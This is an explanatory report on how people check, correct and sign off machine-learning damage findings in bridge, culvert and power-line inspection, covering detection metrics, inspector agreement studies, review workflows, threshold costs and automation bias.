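# Human review of machine-learning damage findings in infrastructure inspection: checking, sign-off and retraining

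## What inspectors look for and what a damage-detection model gives them

Infrastructure inspection is the periodic examination of bridges, tunnels, power lines, industrial plants and similar structures for damage that could make them unsafe or expensive to maintain. For most of its history, a trained person has looked at surfaces up close and recorded any damage. Owners now also collect photographs and sensor readings in bulk, often with drones, and run machine-learning models on them. A damage-detection model is trained on labelled examples and marks the places in a new image that resemble the damage in those examples.

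A *finding* is any place that a model or a person has marked as possible damage. Software often merges findings from overlapping images into one. A model finding that awaits a person's decision is a *candidate*. A *reviewer*, usually an inspector or an analyst, accepts, corrects or rejects each candidate. A *supervisor* then checks the report and takes responsibility for releasing it. *Sign-off* is the recorded act that makes the report final. Afterwards the owner or the model's supplier may retrain the model on the reviewer's decisions, so the retrained model can repeat a reviewer's mistakes. Some of those mistakes start with the model's own output, because people tend to follow an automated aid without checking it enough, which is called *automation bias*.

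*Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (Bridge Engineering Center, 2025) describes a model, sponsored by the Iowa Department of Transportation, for finding cracks and broken concrete in drone photographs. In Illinois, the electricity company ComEd began a trial in 2025 that looks for damaged poles, according to CBS News' *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles*. New York's regulators opened an audit on 17 September 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI in general. They see new risks to critical infrastructure, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). These cases do not show how many owners rely on damage detection from day to day. For British bridges, *Analysis of visual inspection data for a sample of highway bridges* (Bennetts, Vardanega and colleagues, 2022) still described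 inspection by eye as the most common form of monitoring.

### Damage on a concrete bridge

Concrete is strong in compression but weak in tension, so builders cast steel bars (reinforcement, or rebar) into the parts that will stretch. Many of the signs an inspector looks for on a concrete bridge relate to the condition of that steel.

A *crack* is a split in the concrete. Many cracks are harmless, since concrete shrinks as it hardens, but a crack can let water and road salt reach the reinforcing bars, and a wide or growing one can mean that the part is overloaded. *Corrosion* is the rusting of the bars. Rust takes up more room than the original steel, so it pushes the covering concrete outwards. The cover first separates along a hidden plane, called delamination, and sounds hollow when struck with a hammer. It then breaks away, which is *spalling*, and leaves *exposed reinforcement*. Rusting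 also thins the bars, which reduces the load the bridge can carry. Rust stains and efflorescence (white salts that water carries out through a crack) are surface signs of possible damage inside.

Official lists give different kinds of damage separate codes. Wisconsin's Department of Transportation, for example, has one code for delamination, spalls and patched areas, another for exposed rebar and a third for cracking. A single corroding bar can cause damage that falls under all three codes within a few inches, so two careful inspectors can record the same spot differently.

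On a routine inspection, the inspector typically reads the previous report, walks the deck, and looks over the beams, bearings and piers from the ground or a lift. England also has principal inspections, typically every six years, in which the inspector gets within touching distance of the surface. For a single crack, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) asks its field crews to record the greatest width (read off a printed comparison card), the depth if they can estimate it, and any moisture, rust or exposed rebar. In prestressed concrete, where tensioned steel squeezes the member together, a crack wider than 0.006 inches (about 0.15 mm) is enough for the team leader to notify the owner. For a network of fine cracks, the inspector draws a boundary around the network and records the whole area as one defect.

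British records require more judgement. In *Viability of bridge inspectors determining defect ratings using photographic images*, Nepomuceno, Vardanega and colleagues (2023) gave participants a form with fields for the component, the defect type, its severity from 1 to 5, its extent from A to E, and the repair priority. Severity is the damage or loss of function in the component, and extent is how far the defect has spread across it.

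US inspectors condense their findings further, into a condition rating from 0 to 9 for each main part of the bridge: the deck that carries the traffic, the superstructure that holds up the deck, and the substructure of piers and abutments. FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) lists the uses of these ratings in its foreword: measuring bridge performance nationally, forecasting repair costs, dividing funds between states, and deciding whether a renovation qualifies for federal money. An urgent finding can go to the owner at once, as with the prestressed crack, but most findings influence repairs more slowly, by lowering a rating.

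### What the model returns

A typical damage detector takes one photograph and returns a list of findings, each with a rectangle, a class such as "crack" or "spall", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other models outline the damage by labelling every pixel. The difference matters for measuring damage, because a rectangle around a diagonal crack contains mostly sound concrete, whereas an outline gives the crack's width and area if the software has the image's scale in millimetres per pixel.

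The confidence score is higher for regions that resemble the training examples of a class. Inspectors cannot assume that eight in ten findings with a score of 0.8 are real unless someone has checked this on images of the same kind.

Developers at Iowa State University's Bridge Engineering Center trained YOLOv7, an existing object detector, on photographs in which people had marked cracks and spalls. To measure the damage, they added a region-growing step, which spreads outwards from a starting pixel to similar neighbours, and a camera calibration, which relates pixels to real lengths. They report that the model detects fine cracks and separates them from the natural segmentation lines in concrete, and that it can detect smaller defects in photographs taken from closer range. Distance is a constraint, since the project's example photographs were taken from 50 and 180 feet away, while an English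 principal inspection puts the inspector within reach of the concrete.

A detector's list contains less than an inspector's record, giving only the type of damage and its position in the image. A person or other software still has to work out which beam the image shows, how severe the damage is and how soon it needs repair. An ordinary camera records only the surface, so delamination that tapping with a hammer would reveal may not show in the image. An empty list can mean either that the wall is sound or that it has a crack the model scored too low to report.

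### Counting right and wrong findings

To test a model, developers run it on images for which they already have a list of the damage, and they match the two lists. They need a rule for what counts as a match. A common one requires the overlap between the model's box and the reference box to be at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. A finding that matches real damage is a *true finding*. A finding where there is no damage is a *false alarm*, or false positive. Damage without a finding is a *miss*, or false negative. Two shares follow from these counts:

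- Precision = true findings ÷ (true findings + false alarms)
- Recall = true findings ÷ (true findings + misses)

Precision is the share of the model's findings that are real damage, and recall is the share of real damage that the model finds. Both depend on the *confidence threshold*, the score above which the software shows a detection to the reviewer. The counts below are invented and assume a bridge with 100 real defects.

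| Confidence threshold | True findings | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55 | 5 | 45 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 45% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds ten more defects but adds seventy false alarms, so the reviewer dismisses seven extra candidates for each extra defect. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed defect would be. Developers often combine the two shares into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. In this example F1 is highest at 0.5 (0.73, against 0.69 at 0.8 and 0.60 at 0.3). But 0.5 is not necessarily the right setting, because F1 gives a missed crack in a main girder the same weight as a stain that a reviewer dismisses in half a minute.

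The table has no column for undamaged places that the model correctly left unflagged, because nobody can count the undamaged places on a wall. Recall is a harder problem because its denominator is all the real damage on the structure, which someone must already have found.

### How far inspectors agree without a model

In 2001 the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published the first comprehensive study of the inspection process since the national bridge inspection programme began in 1971. Forty-nine inspectors from 25 state agencies worked at seven test bridges, using the same information, instructions and tools. They carried out six routine inspections, two in-depth inspections and two inspections under their own states' procedures.

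Different inspectors gave the same main part of a bridge between four and five different ratings on average. From this spread, FHWA predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. The inspectors also rated parts in good condition below the study's reference rating and parts in poor condition above it, so many ratings fell between 5 and 7. This error is more of a problem than random scatter for an owner trying to identify the worst bridges, because averaging over more inspectors would not remove it.

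Inspectors did much worse on small defects. In one in-depth task, they made only 12 correct calls in more than 300 inspections of welded details with small crack indications, a rate under 4%. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12. About 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. The welds were in steel, so the detection rate does not apply to cracks in concrete. Inspectors who found small defects on one bridge were also more likely to find them on another. This pattern probably generalizes better than the detection rate, and it suggests that part of the difference in performance comes from the individual inspector.

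The survey of a bridge deck for delamination is closer to the concrete case. Twenty-two teams sounded the deck, almost all of them by dragging a chain across it. The study measured about 19% of the deck as delaminated, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that. The teams averaged 13%, but they disagreed so much about where the damage was that their marked areas together covered 69% of the deck. The areas that at least five teams had marked came to 21% of the deck and matched the reference map fairly well. Some of the scatter may be drawing error, because the teams could not mark the deck itself and had to sketch on unlined paper. Some teams drew a rectangle around each delamination, while others traced its edge and reported much smaller areas. A model's boxes and outlines would differ in the same way.

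British work has since tested inspectors during their ordinary duties. For *The Management of Bridges*, Bennetts (2019) chose 200 bridges to represent those managed by Highways England, which then ran England's main roads. An inspector from the engineering firm WSP visited each bridge, usually during the scheduled principal inspection, and scored a sample of its defects independently of the official inspector. The WSP inspectors recorded 1,373 defects, and Bennetts found no counterpart in the official reports for 28% of them. Inspectors can record the same damage differently, so the 28% is not a miss rate. Where rust is breaking through paint, for example, one inspector may log a single corrosion defect and another may log both a paint defect and a corrosion defect. The comparison also doesn't show what the WSP inspectors overlooked.

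For the 988 defects that did match, the two inspectors chose the same type in 58% of cases, the same severity in 53% and the same extent in 59%. They agreed on all three in only 21%. They agreed more often, in 78% of cases, on the broader class of defect. Agreement was particularly low for cracks and loss of concrete, the two kinds of damage that the Iowa model detects. Bennetts suggests that the coding scheme offers too many types to choose from for these defects.

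Incompetence is an unlikely explanation. Bennetts and colleagues judged that 81% of the inspections of the same 200 bridges complied fully with the official standard and 93% kept to its spirit. Most of the inspectors seemed experienced and suited to the job. They were hindered by lifts that could not reach part of the structure, vegetation over the walls and poor light at night. Bennetts and colleagues also suspect that a lack of consistent, up-to-date guidance on recording defects contributed.

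A person who reviews a model's candidates usually works from photographs, which changes the task again. Nepomuceno and colleagues gave ten participants photographs from earlier inspections of ten British bridges, one bridge each. The participants found 67 of the 100 distinct findings that the site inspectors had recorded. They did better on findings of severity 3 or above (78%) than on milder ones (63%). For the 67 shared findings, participants and site inspectors agreed on the class in 63% of cases, the severity in 49% and the extent in 33%, and participants tended to rate damage as more severe. Several complained that they could not judge scale or tell which part of the bridge they were looking at. The sample is small, and one participant had never done an official inspection. However, the site inspectors had taken the photographs themselves, often to document damage they had already found,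 so the pictures gave participants hints that would be missing from a drone's photographs of every surface.

The participants also recorded damage that was missing from the site record. If a defect is counted once for each component it affected, the two groups together recorded 249 defects. The site inspectors recorded 196 of these and the participants recorded 206. Neither list was complete, and Nepomuceno and colleagues declined to treat either as ground truth.

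A developer who scores a model against one inspector's record treats that record as the truth. A real crack that the inspector left out then counts as a false alarm, and a crack that both the inspector and the model missed is not counted at all. A recall of 80% means that the model found 80% of what one person wrote down. The deck survey suggests that a more reliable reference would keep only the places that several inspectors mark independently, but most of the 22 teams would have had to visit the same bridge just to improve the reference.

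## How model detections become a reviewed list of defects

A detector that scans overlapping photographs returns far more boxes than a bridge has defects. Some boxes land on trees or the road, and one patch of rust can appear in half a dozen photographs. Software therefore discards some boxes and merges others before a person reviews the rest. *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion* (Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen, 2025) gives the counts at each stage of this process for the Merendreebrug, a road bridge near Ghent, Belgium, that crosses a waterway on seven concrete girders.

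### From 16,822 boxes to 66 findings

A drone flew seven passes under the deck, about 5 metres from the concrete, and took 1,282 photographs in 19 minutes. Software combined these with photographs of the rest of the bridge into a 3D model, which took 28.6 hours of computing.

The team trained and validated their detector, a version of YOLOv8, on 2,000 photographs from conventional inspections. They labelled only exposed reinforcement, because it is easier to recognize than fine cracks. They set a low confidence threshold of 0.1 to miss as little as possible. The detector returned 16,822 boxes, about 13 per photograph.

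The software places each box on the bridge by tracing a line from the camera through the box until it hits the 3D model. The team had divided the model by hand into parts such as the road surface, the ground and the underside of the deck, so each box received a part as well as a position. They discarded boxes whose lines hit nothing or hit a part outside the inspection, then merged boxes with centres within 0.3 metres of each other into one candidate.

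| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Detector output | | 16,822 boxes |
| Discard boxes that miss the 3D model | 2,194 | 14,628 boxes |
| Discard boxes on the road surface | 1,972 | 12,656 boxes |
| Discard boxes on the ground | 1,594 | 11,062 boxes |
| Discard boxes on streetlights, signs and other installations | 252 | 10,810 boxes |
| Merge boxes within 0.3 m | | 1,813 candidates |
| Include or exclude each candidate | 1,747 | 66 findings |

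The review screen showed several photographs of each candidate at once, with the boxes drawn on them, and the reviewer included or excluded the candidate with a single key press. The 1,813 decisions took 4 hours, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, reviewing the 10,810 unmerged boxes would have taken 24 hours, so merging saved the reviewer much more time than discarding boxes by position did. The reviewer kept 3.6% of the candidates.

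A second pass of 15 minutes assigned a type to each of the 66 findings and added notes where useful. The final list had 24 exposed bars, 16 corrosion spots, 9 probable delaminations, 8 spalls without visible steel, 5 cracks and 4 cases of drainage damage. The detector had not been trained to find the 42 defects other than exposed bars. It presumably flagged them because the threshold was low and they looked a little like exposed bars. It also frequently flagged concrete joints, dirt and spider webs by mistake. The 42 extra findings were useful on this bridge, but they are weak evidence that the same detector would find cracks on another one.

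### How much damage the list could lack

Bartczak and colleagues measured a recall of 0.42 on 18 of the drone photographs. They had also used these photographs to choose the detector's settings, so the figure is probably slightly too high. But it may understate the share of exposed bars found, because it counts boxes in single photographs and most places under the deck appear in several. If a defect appeared in six photographs and the detector had an independent 42% chance of finding it in each, it would have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. Misses are not independent, however, since a thin bar in deep shadow is hard to see in all six. The share of exposed bars that reached the review could therefore be anywhere between 42% and 96%. There is no estimate for cracks and spalls because the detector had only one class.

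Comparing the results with a conventional inspection would have been a useful check, but the team left that for later work. Earlier inspections had documented exposed bars, spalling, corrosion stains, delamination and corroded drainage pipes on the bridge. The new list includes the same kinds of damage, but the team did not test whether they are in the same places. Even a comparison would not establish recall, because inspectors leave a lot of damage out of their own reports.

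Reviewers could not add findings in the interface. If they noticed a spall next to a spider web that the detector had boxed, they could only mention it in the notes. Bartczak and colleagues recommend letting reviewers add damage and giving them a detailed 3D model to search for large spalls, which are difficult for the detector to identify. Some concrete was also missing from the photographs because the drone had to keep a safe distance from the piers.

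Discarding and merging can lose damage too. If the 3D model has a hole where there is a real defect, the box around that defect passes through the hole and is discarded as background. An owner could check for this by reviewing a random sample of discarded boxes. Reviewing 100 would take about 13 minutes at the Merendree pace. Merging by distance turns two small defects 20 centimetres apart into one candidate, and it can leave a long crack as several. Reviewers could not split or join candidates by hand, so the 66 findings may not be 66 separate defects.

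### Which candidates are worth showing

A threshold of 0.1 produced about 26 rejected candidates for each one kept. Whether that was too many depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a miss. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the candidate is real damage
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer recognizes the damage if it is real
- *M*, the cost of missing it
- *r*, the cost of reviewing one candidate

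If the software hides the candidate, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If the software shows it, the owner pays *r* for the review and still misses the damage when the reviewer fails to recognize it, so the expected cost is *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *M*. Showing the candidate is cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *M* > *r*

The rule assumes that nobody would find the damage otherwise. It also leaves out the cost of wrongly accepting a false alarm.

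Suppose a reviewer costs €90 an hour, so an 8-second decision costs €0.20. Suppose also that leaving a small spall until the next inspection adds €100 to the repair, and that the reviewer recognizes 90% of real spalls. The software should then show any candidate with *p* above 0.20 ÷ (0.9 × 100), which is 0.22%, or about one chance in 450. For a crack in a main girder, where a miss might cost €10,000, the limit drops to one in 45,000. When a decision takes 8 seconds, saving the reviewer's time is almost never a good reason to hide a candidate.

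A better reason is that *d* may fall as false alarms multiply. In the invented bridge with 100 real defects, the reviewer sees 80 of them among 120 candidates at a threshold of 0.5, and 90 among 200 at 0.3. The 80 extra candidates include 10 real defects, so their average *p* is 12.5% and under the rule they should be shown. If *d* is 90% at both settings, the lower threshold raises the number of defects found from 72 to 81. But if the extra dismissals make the reviewer hastier and *d* drops to 78%, the reviewer finds only 70, two fewer than at 0.5. The lower threshold finds more defects only if *d* stays above about 80%.

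The rule fails here because it applies to each candidate separately, while an extra candidate can make the reviewer worse at assessing all the others. An owner choosing a threshold should therefore compare whole lists, using the damage that reviewers find at each setting. The Merendree study has no estimate of *d*, so it can't show whether a higher threshold would have produced a better list.

Owners also need a value for *p*, but the detector's score is not a probability. They can instead use past decisions to estimate *p* × *d*, the product that the rule needs. If reviewers rarely accept false alarms, this product is approximately the share of candidates they accept at a given score. For all the Merendree candidates, the share was 3.6%. At €90 an hour, the first pass would have cost €360, or about €5.50 per finding, which is cheap for almost any structural defect. This is an average over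 all scores, however, and the candidates just above the threshold, which a higher threshold would remove, probably contained less damage and cost more per finding.

The balance changes when a false alarm takes more than a glance at a screen to dismiss. *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* (Masabathula, Vanapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at an electricity company in Andhra Pradesh, India. Field staff photograph poles with their phones, and models check for leaning poles, tilted crossarms and trees too close to the wires. The application automatically records each detection as a pending repair, so a false alarm can send out a crew, which may also need permission to switch off the line. With an *r* that high, showing fewer doubtful findings makes sense.

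For trees near wires, the team used labelled validation images to choose the threshold with the highest recall among those with at least 85% precision. On 3,298 images from the pilot, precision was only 73%, even though the share of safe images wrongly flagged had fallen from 11.0% to 8.7%. Precision fell because risky trees were less common in the field. They appeared in 20% of the pilot images, compared with about 46% of the validation images (inferred from the published rates). When real cases are rarer, the same rate of false alarms produces more false alarms for each real case. A minimum precision set on one collection of images does not carry over to a network with less damage, so the owner has to check precision again after deployment.

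### What the reviewer can do and what the record should keep

Reviewers can shorten a list quickly using only "include" and "exclude", but these two actions do not cover everything they may conclude from a photograph. A fuller set of actions would be the following.

| Action | When to use it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The damage is real, and its class and outline are right | Severity and extent, if the reviewer assigns them |
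| Correct | The damage is real, but the class, outline or measurement is wrong | The new value beside the model's value, and how the reviewer measured it |
| Reject | There is no damage | A reason, such as joint, dirt, spider web or shadow |
| Add | The reviewer sees damage that has no candidate | Photograph, outline and class, and whether the threshold or a filter had removed a detection there |
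| Send for a site visit | The photographs cannot settle the question | What to check, where, who will go and by when, and later the answer |

For every action, the software can fill in the rest of the record automatically: the reviewer's name, the time, the photographs on screen, the model version, the confidence threshold, and the original box, class and score. If the candidate combines several boxes, the record should list them all.

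The software needs to keep the model's original output as well as any correction. Suppose a model measures a crack in prestressed concrete at 0.1 mm and the reviewer changes this to 0.2 mm, which is past the width at which US team leaders notify the owner. The report would be wrong if it used the model's figure, but if the software keeps only the reviewer's, nobody can later discover that the model undersizes cracks around that width. The model's version number is also necessary because a new model draws different boxes on the same photograph, so an acceptance rate that mixes two versions isn't accurate for either.

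Reviewers may often have to correct the outline of a defect, since some developers accept loose boxes. *A Code-Conforming Computer Vision Framework for Visual Inspection* (2026) describes VIADUCT, an Italian tool that runs a detector on photographs from routine bridge inspections. Its developers counted a detection as correct if it had the right class and overlapped the reference box by at least 0.1, rather than the more usual 0.5, because they cared more about the type of damage than its exact position. That is reasonable for a list of defect types, but a reviewer who needs the area of a spall would have to redraw many of the boxes.

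A single reject key is not enough, because "there is no damage here", "the photograph is too dark to tell" and "nobody has looked at this yet" are different states, and only the first is a rejection. The Merendree reviewers marked two of the four drainage findings as uncertain, but this recorded their doubt only about candidates they had decided to keep. A doubtful candidate that they excluded looks the same in the list as an obvious false detection, such as a spider web.

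Choosing a reason for each of the 1,747 rejections at Merendree would have lengthened the first pass from 4 hours to 5, if each choice took 2 seconds. Assigning a key to each of the most common false alarms would reduce the extra time. The reasons would show which false alarms to tackle first, for example with the second model that Bartczak and colleagues suggest for recognizing undamaged concrete. Anyone who wants to reuse rejected findings as training examples will also need the reasons.

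Related software for manufactured parts gives inspectors more actions to choose from. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) describe the software, which they developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Inspectors there used to open each image in a viewer and type their observations and decision into a spreadsheet, which did not record where the defect was or why they had rejected the part. In the new tools, AnnoMate and MicroSentryAI, one model colours the regions that look unusual and a second model outlines them. The inspector accepts, rejects or redraws each outline, then separately confirms whether the whole image passes.

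The separate decision on the image would be useful on bridges too, because an empty list would then record that a person had looked and found nothing. The Merendree review assessed candidates one at a time, so it produced no such record for the rest of the concrete.

Inspectors using MicroSentryAI can also adjust the detection threshold. The developers had good reason to allow this, because performance varied a lot when they tested 19 models on metal parts photographed under three colour profiles. One model's score, an average of the F1 for good and defective parts, fell from 0.86 on one profile to 0.17 on another. But two inspectors using different thresholds may review different lists from the same image, so the record has to include each inspector's setting. Szklarzewski and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tools save time or make inspectors more consistent.

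### Who has the last word on a measurement

When a model also measures the damage, the interface has to determine whose measurement goes into the report. In *Supplemental Data Collection and Processing for Bridge Safety Inspections Utilizing Mixed Reality*, Sarlo, Gabbard and colleagues (2025) tested several options for Virginia's Department of Transportation using an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the structure. Twenty students measured cracks on five concrete beams in five ways. The traditional method used a folding ruler for the cracked area and a printed card for the crack's width. The table compares the other four methods with this one.

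| Method | Who decides | Time | Error in cracked area | Extra error in crack width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person places and sizes all the markers | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 0.2 in (5 mm) |
| Human Refines CV | The software proposes markers and the person can change any of them | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 0.2 in (5 mm) |
| CV Refines Human | The person places markers, and the software snaps them to the crack it detected and sets the width | Faster | No clear difference | About 0.8 in (20 mm) |
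| Fully Automated | The software decides and the person can only retake the photograph | Faster | Larger, with areas too small | About 0.8 in (20 mm) |

The width errors are very large compared with ordinary bridge cracks. Some of the beams had been loaded until they broke and had cracks up to 3 inches wide, and the detector performed poorly on cracks wider than half an inch. The size of the errors is therefore a poor guide to how the methods would perform on hairline cracks. The direction of the errors is a concern, because the methods underestimated crack widths.

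Of the two mixed methods, Human Refines CV produced much smaller errors. The software acted first, and the person could correct its width measurement. In CV Refines Human, the person acted first, but the software set the width and the person could not change it, and the errors were as large as with full automation. On these beams, the ability to correct the software's measurement seems to have mattered more than whether the person or the software went first.

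Sarlo and colleagues recommend combining automation with human correction, but correcting the model's proposals (Human Refines CV) showed no clear advantage in time or accuracy over placing the markers by hand. The experiment may have understated the model's value, because the participants already knew which cracks to measure. A model might help most by finding cracks that a person would overlook, which the task did not test.

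Two professional inspectors tried three of the methods, including the ruler and card. Unlike the students, they found the headset more work than their usual tools, and they were slower with it on average. Years of practice with a ruler may explain part of this, but two people are too few to tell how much.

Three other inspectors then used a later version under a concrete bridge in Roanoke. It was so dark that they needed a flashlight, and the software could detect only the part of the crack that the flashlight lit. They measured the crack's width with a printed card and entered it by hand. The software used the measurements to suggest one of four condition states, the US scale for how bad a defect is, and the inspector made the final choice. The inspectors liked the interface, but the state's Structure and Bridge Division concluded that augmented reality was not ready for real inspections.

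Gabbard and Sarlo (2025) reached a similar conclusion about control in *InspectAR*, part of a companion project for New Mexico. They recommend that the inspector guide the computer vision and be free to bypass it altogether. They note that participants in the Virginia experiment disliked automated methods they could not correct. They also describe an earlier tool for spalling that let inspectors adjust the detection threshold, much as MicroSentryAI does.

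Several US states are now funding a version for steel bridges, where repeated traffic loads cause fatigue cracks. According to Caltrans' *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one model will mark regions that may contain a crack, and the inspector can then examine them more closely with a second, video-based method. The project is due to finish in September 2027.

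### Checks before the expert and after the repair

So far, a single reviewer has judged the model's detections from the same photographs the model used. A project on the Erie Canal in New York State added a second, closer photograph and a second group of reviewers. In *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal*, Turkar, Dighe and Dantu (2025) sent a four-legged robot through a culvert, a drainage pipe 66 metres long and 1.2 metres across. The robot took a wide photograph every 5 metres. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, proposed regions that looked damaged and gave a reason for each. The robot then moved, lit the region and photographed it from close range. The same model used the new photograph to label each proposal confirmed, partially confirmed or not confirmed.

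A robot's close-up serves the same purpose as the site-visit action, which is to collect better evidence when a photograph is too poor to decide from. At Merendree, a robot or drone could have gone back to photograph the two uncertain drainage findings. The model's label for the close-up is weaker evidence than the photograph, because a model that mistakes a mineral stain for rust from far away may make the same mistake up close. A reviewer should see both pictures and be able to overrule the label.

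To evaluate the proposals, Turkar and colleagues showed eight scenes to two experts from the New York Canal Corporation and to eight people without inspection expertise, who had first read an official inspection report. The lay reviewers agreed with the model's reasons for 74% of the regions and the experts for 61%. However, the experts believed that the model had missed nothing significant in 94% of cases, compared with 60% for the lay reviewers. These answers are opinions and do not measure recall. The experts' figure reflects one expert's doubts about one scene.

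Turkar and colleagues suggest that lay reviewers could do a first check, a "step 0", to spare the experts some work. The saving looks modest in their data, because the lay reviewers would have passed on to the experts about three-quarters of the regions, including many that the experts disagreed with. In one scene, the lay reviewers accepted 71% of the model's reasons and the experts accepted none.

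A first check also adds another chance to reject real damage. If the lay reviewer and the expert would each recognize 90% of it, and their mistakes are independent, only 81% passes both checks, so *d* in the threshold rule falls from 0.9 to 0.81. An owner could avoid most of this loss by having lay reviewers sort the candidates, with the most likely damage first, and leaving rejections to the expert, but the expert would then still have to look at every candidate.

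In the Indian power company's pilot, a worker photographed the pole again after a repair, and the system determined whether the defect was gone. If only part of the problem was fixed, the rest stayed on the list. Field staff surveyed 3,810 poles on five lines, and the system recorded 1,222 defects, of which 900 were trees too close to the wires. By the end of the study, crews had repaired only 84 of the defects, mainly because permission to switch off the lines was hard to get.

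Unlike the Merendree list, this design clearly records what happened to each finding. But Masabathula and colleagues describe no step at which a person can reject a finding before it joins the repair list. If the 73% precision from the field test holds for the 900 tree findings, about 240 of them are false alarms. A crew sent to one of these poles has nothing to fix, and its new photograph goes back to the system that raised the false alarm. Unless the crew can close the entry with a reason, the false alarm may stay on the list.

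## How seeing the model's findings first changes what reviewers find

A reviewer who opens a photograph with boxes already on it starts from the model's findings. One consequence is automation bias, which the psychologists Mosier and Skitka defined in 1996 as using an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, used their definition to study how inspectors check a machine's list of findings. NDT uses ultrasound, eddy currents and similar methods to examine parts without damaging them. Her experiment is one of the few to test people from the inspection trades, so much of the other evidence comes from simulators and hospitals.

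### Omission errors, commission errors and distrust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is overlooking damage because the model did not flag it. For example, the model might mark a spall on a bridge pier but not a hairline crack a metre away that scored just below the confidence threshold. The reviewer accepts the spall and opens the next photograph without noticing the crack. A *commission error* is accepting a wrong finding or measurement because the model supplied it. For example, a reviewer might accept a construction joint labelled as a crack, or leave a crack width at 0.1 mm when zooming in would have shown 0.2 mm.

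Both definitions require that the aid caused the error, which makes these errors hard to measure. People overlook plenty of damage without any aid, as FHWA's inspectors did with small cracks in welds. If the reviewer would also have overlooked the hairline crack on an unmarked photograph, the model did not cause the miss. Researchers can attribute misses to the aid only by comparing people who have it with people who do not.

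In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the failure of pilots and plant operators to monitor an automatic system, and that attention is central to both. Researchers had until then mostly studied the two separately. A person with an aid can attend less to what it covers and spend the time on something else, such as the next photograph. This works well as long as the aid is right, but when it is wrong, the person has not gathered the information that would reveal the mistake. According to the studies that Bertović reviews, this happens most when people are busy and the aid has been reliable.

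Omission errors follow directly from this account, but commission errors are harder to explain because the reviewer is looking straight at the flagged spot. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues suggested three ways they could happen: the person may skip some of the checks, do them but discount a result that contradicts the aid, or look at the contradiction without taking it in. With the crack width, the reviewer might never measure it, measure 0.2 mm and decide that the software must be right, or look at the scale without noticing that the software's figure is wrong. Requiring reviewers to zoom in on every candidate would help only with the skipped checks.

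Reviewers can also reject correct advice, which Parasuraman and Riley called *disuse* in 1997. It often starts after people see the aid make an obvious mistake. In military experiments on target detection, which Bertović cites, between 55% and 84% of participants underused the aid. Wickens and Dixon suggested that people will not trust an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time. The detector at Merendree falls far below that, since the reviewer rejected 26 candidates for each one kept. However, a reviewer who distrusts the detector's boxes may still leave the rest of the photograph unsearched, so disuse does not protect against omission errors.

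### Seven planted errors in a weld report

Bertović's experiment concerned eddy-current testing of welds on the metal canisters planned for disposing of spent nuclear fuel. A coil induces currents in the metal, and a defect disturbs them. Software lists the *indications*, signals that may come from a defect, with the position and size of each. An inspector checks the list and signs the report. In an earlier risk assessment, specialists in nondestructive testing had rated eddy-current testing as less prone to human failure than other methods because they trusted this kind of software. Bertović wanted to know what happens when the software is wrong.

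Seventy NDT trainees from two organizations that train materials inspectors took part. They had never evaluated data of this kind, so they first had 30 minutes of training. Each trainee then received seven images of welds with 36 real indications in total, along with completed report forms and snapshots marking the reported indications. The trainees believed that software had produced the reports, but Bertović had prepared them and planted seven errors: three missing indications, two wrong sizes and two false alarms.

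The trainees had to check that the report listed every indication and gave its correct size. To check a size, they zoomed in, got a cut-off value for that indication from a spreadsheet, and measured the connected pixels that met it. Half had read that the software's results were "almost always correct" and the other half that they were "not always correct". The wording did not detectably change how they rated the software afterwards, so Bertović analysed everyone together. She excluded two people who had changed almost every size, which left 68.

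| Type of error | In the software's report | Planted errors left uncorrected (average) | All errors after checking (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing indication | 3 | 1.75 | 2.06 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 4.82 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |

On average, the trainees left 3.79 of the seven planted errors in the report, or 54%. Everyone left at least one.

Bertović had usable screen recordings for 44 of the participants. All 44 opened every image, but only 57% zoomed in on all 36 indications and 39% measured them all. The 17 people who left two or three missing indications out of the report had zoomed in and measured less often than the other 27. People who accepted more of the wrong sizes and false alarms had also zoomed in less, but had not measured significantly less. Bertović suggests that some of them measured an indication and kept the software's figure anyway, which would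 be one of the ways of making this kind of error that Manzey and colleagues described.

These results fit the attention account, but they do not prove that looking less caused the errors, because a careful person would probably both zoom in more and catch more mistakes. The zoom count also included the three missing indications, so people who failed to notice them had a lower count for that reason alone.

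Trainees who caught their first error among the first seven indications later accepted fewer of the planted errors than those who caught it later (2.86 against 4.12 on average), but this may be because careful people catch errors sooner. Trainees whose personality questionnaires showed a low appetite for risk accepted more of the four wrong sizes and false alarms than the others did (2.41 against 1.66 on average). Contradicting the software may feel riskier to them than accepting its findings. If so, an owner cannot count on cautious inspectors to challenge it.

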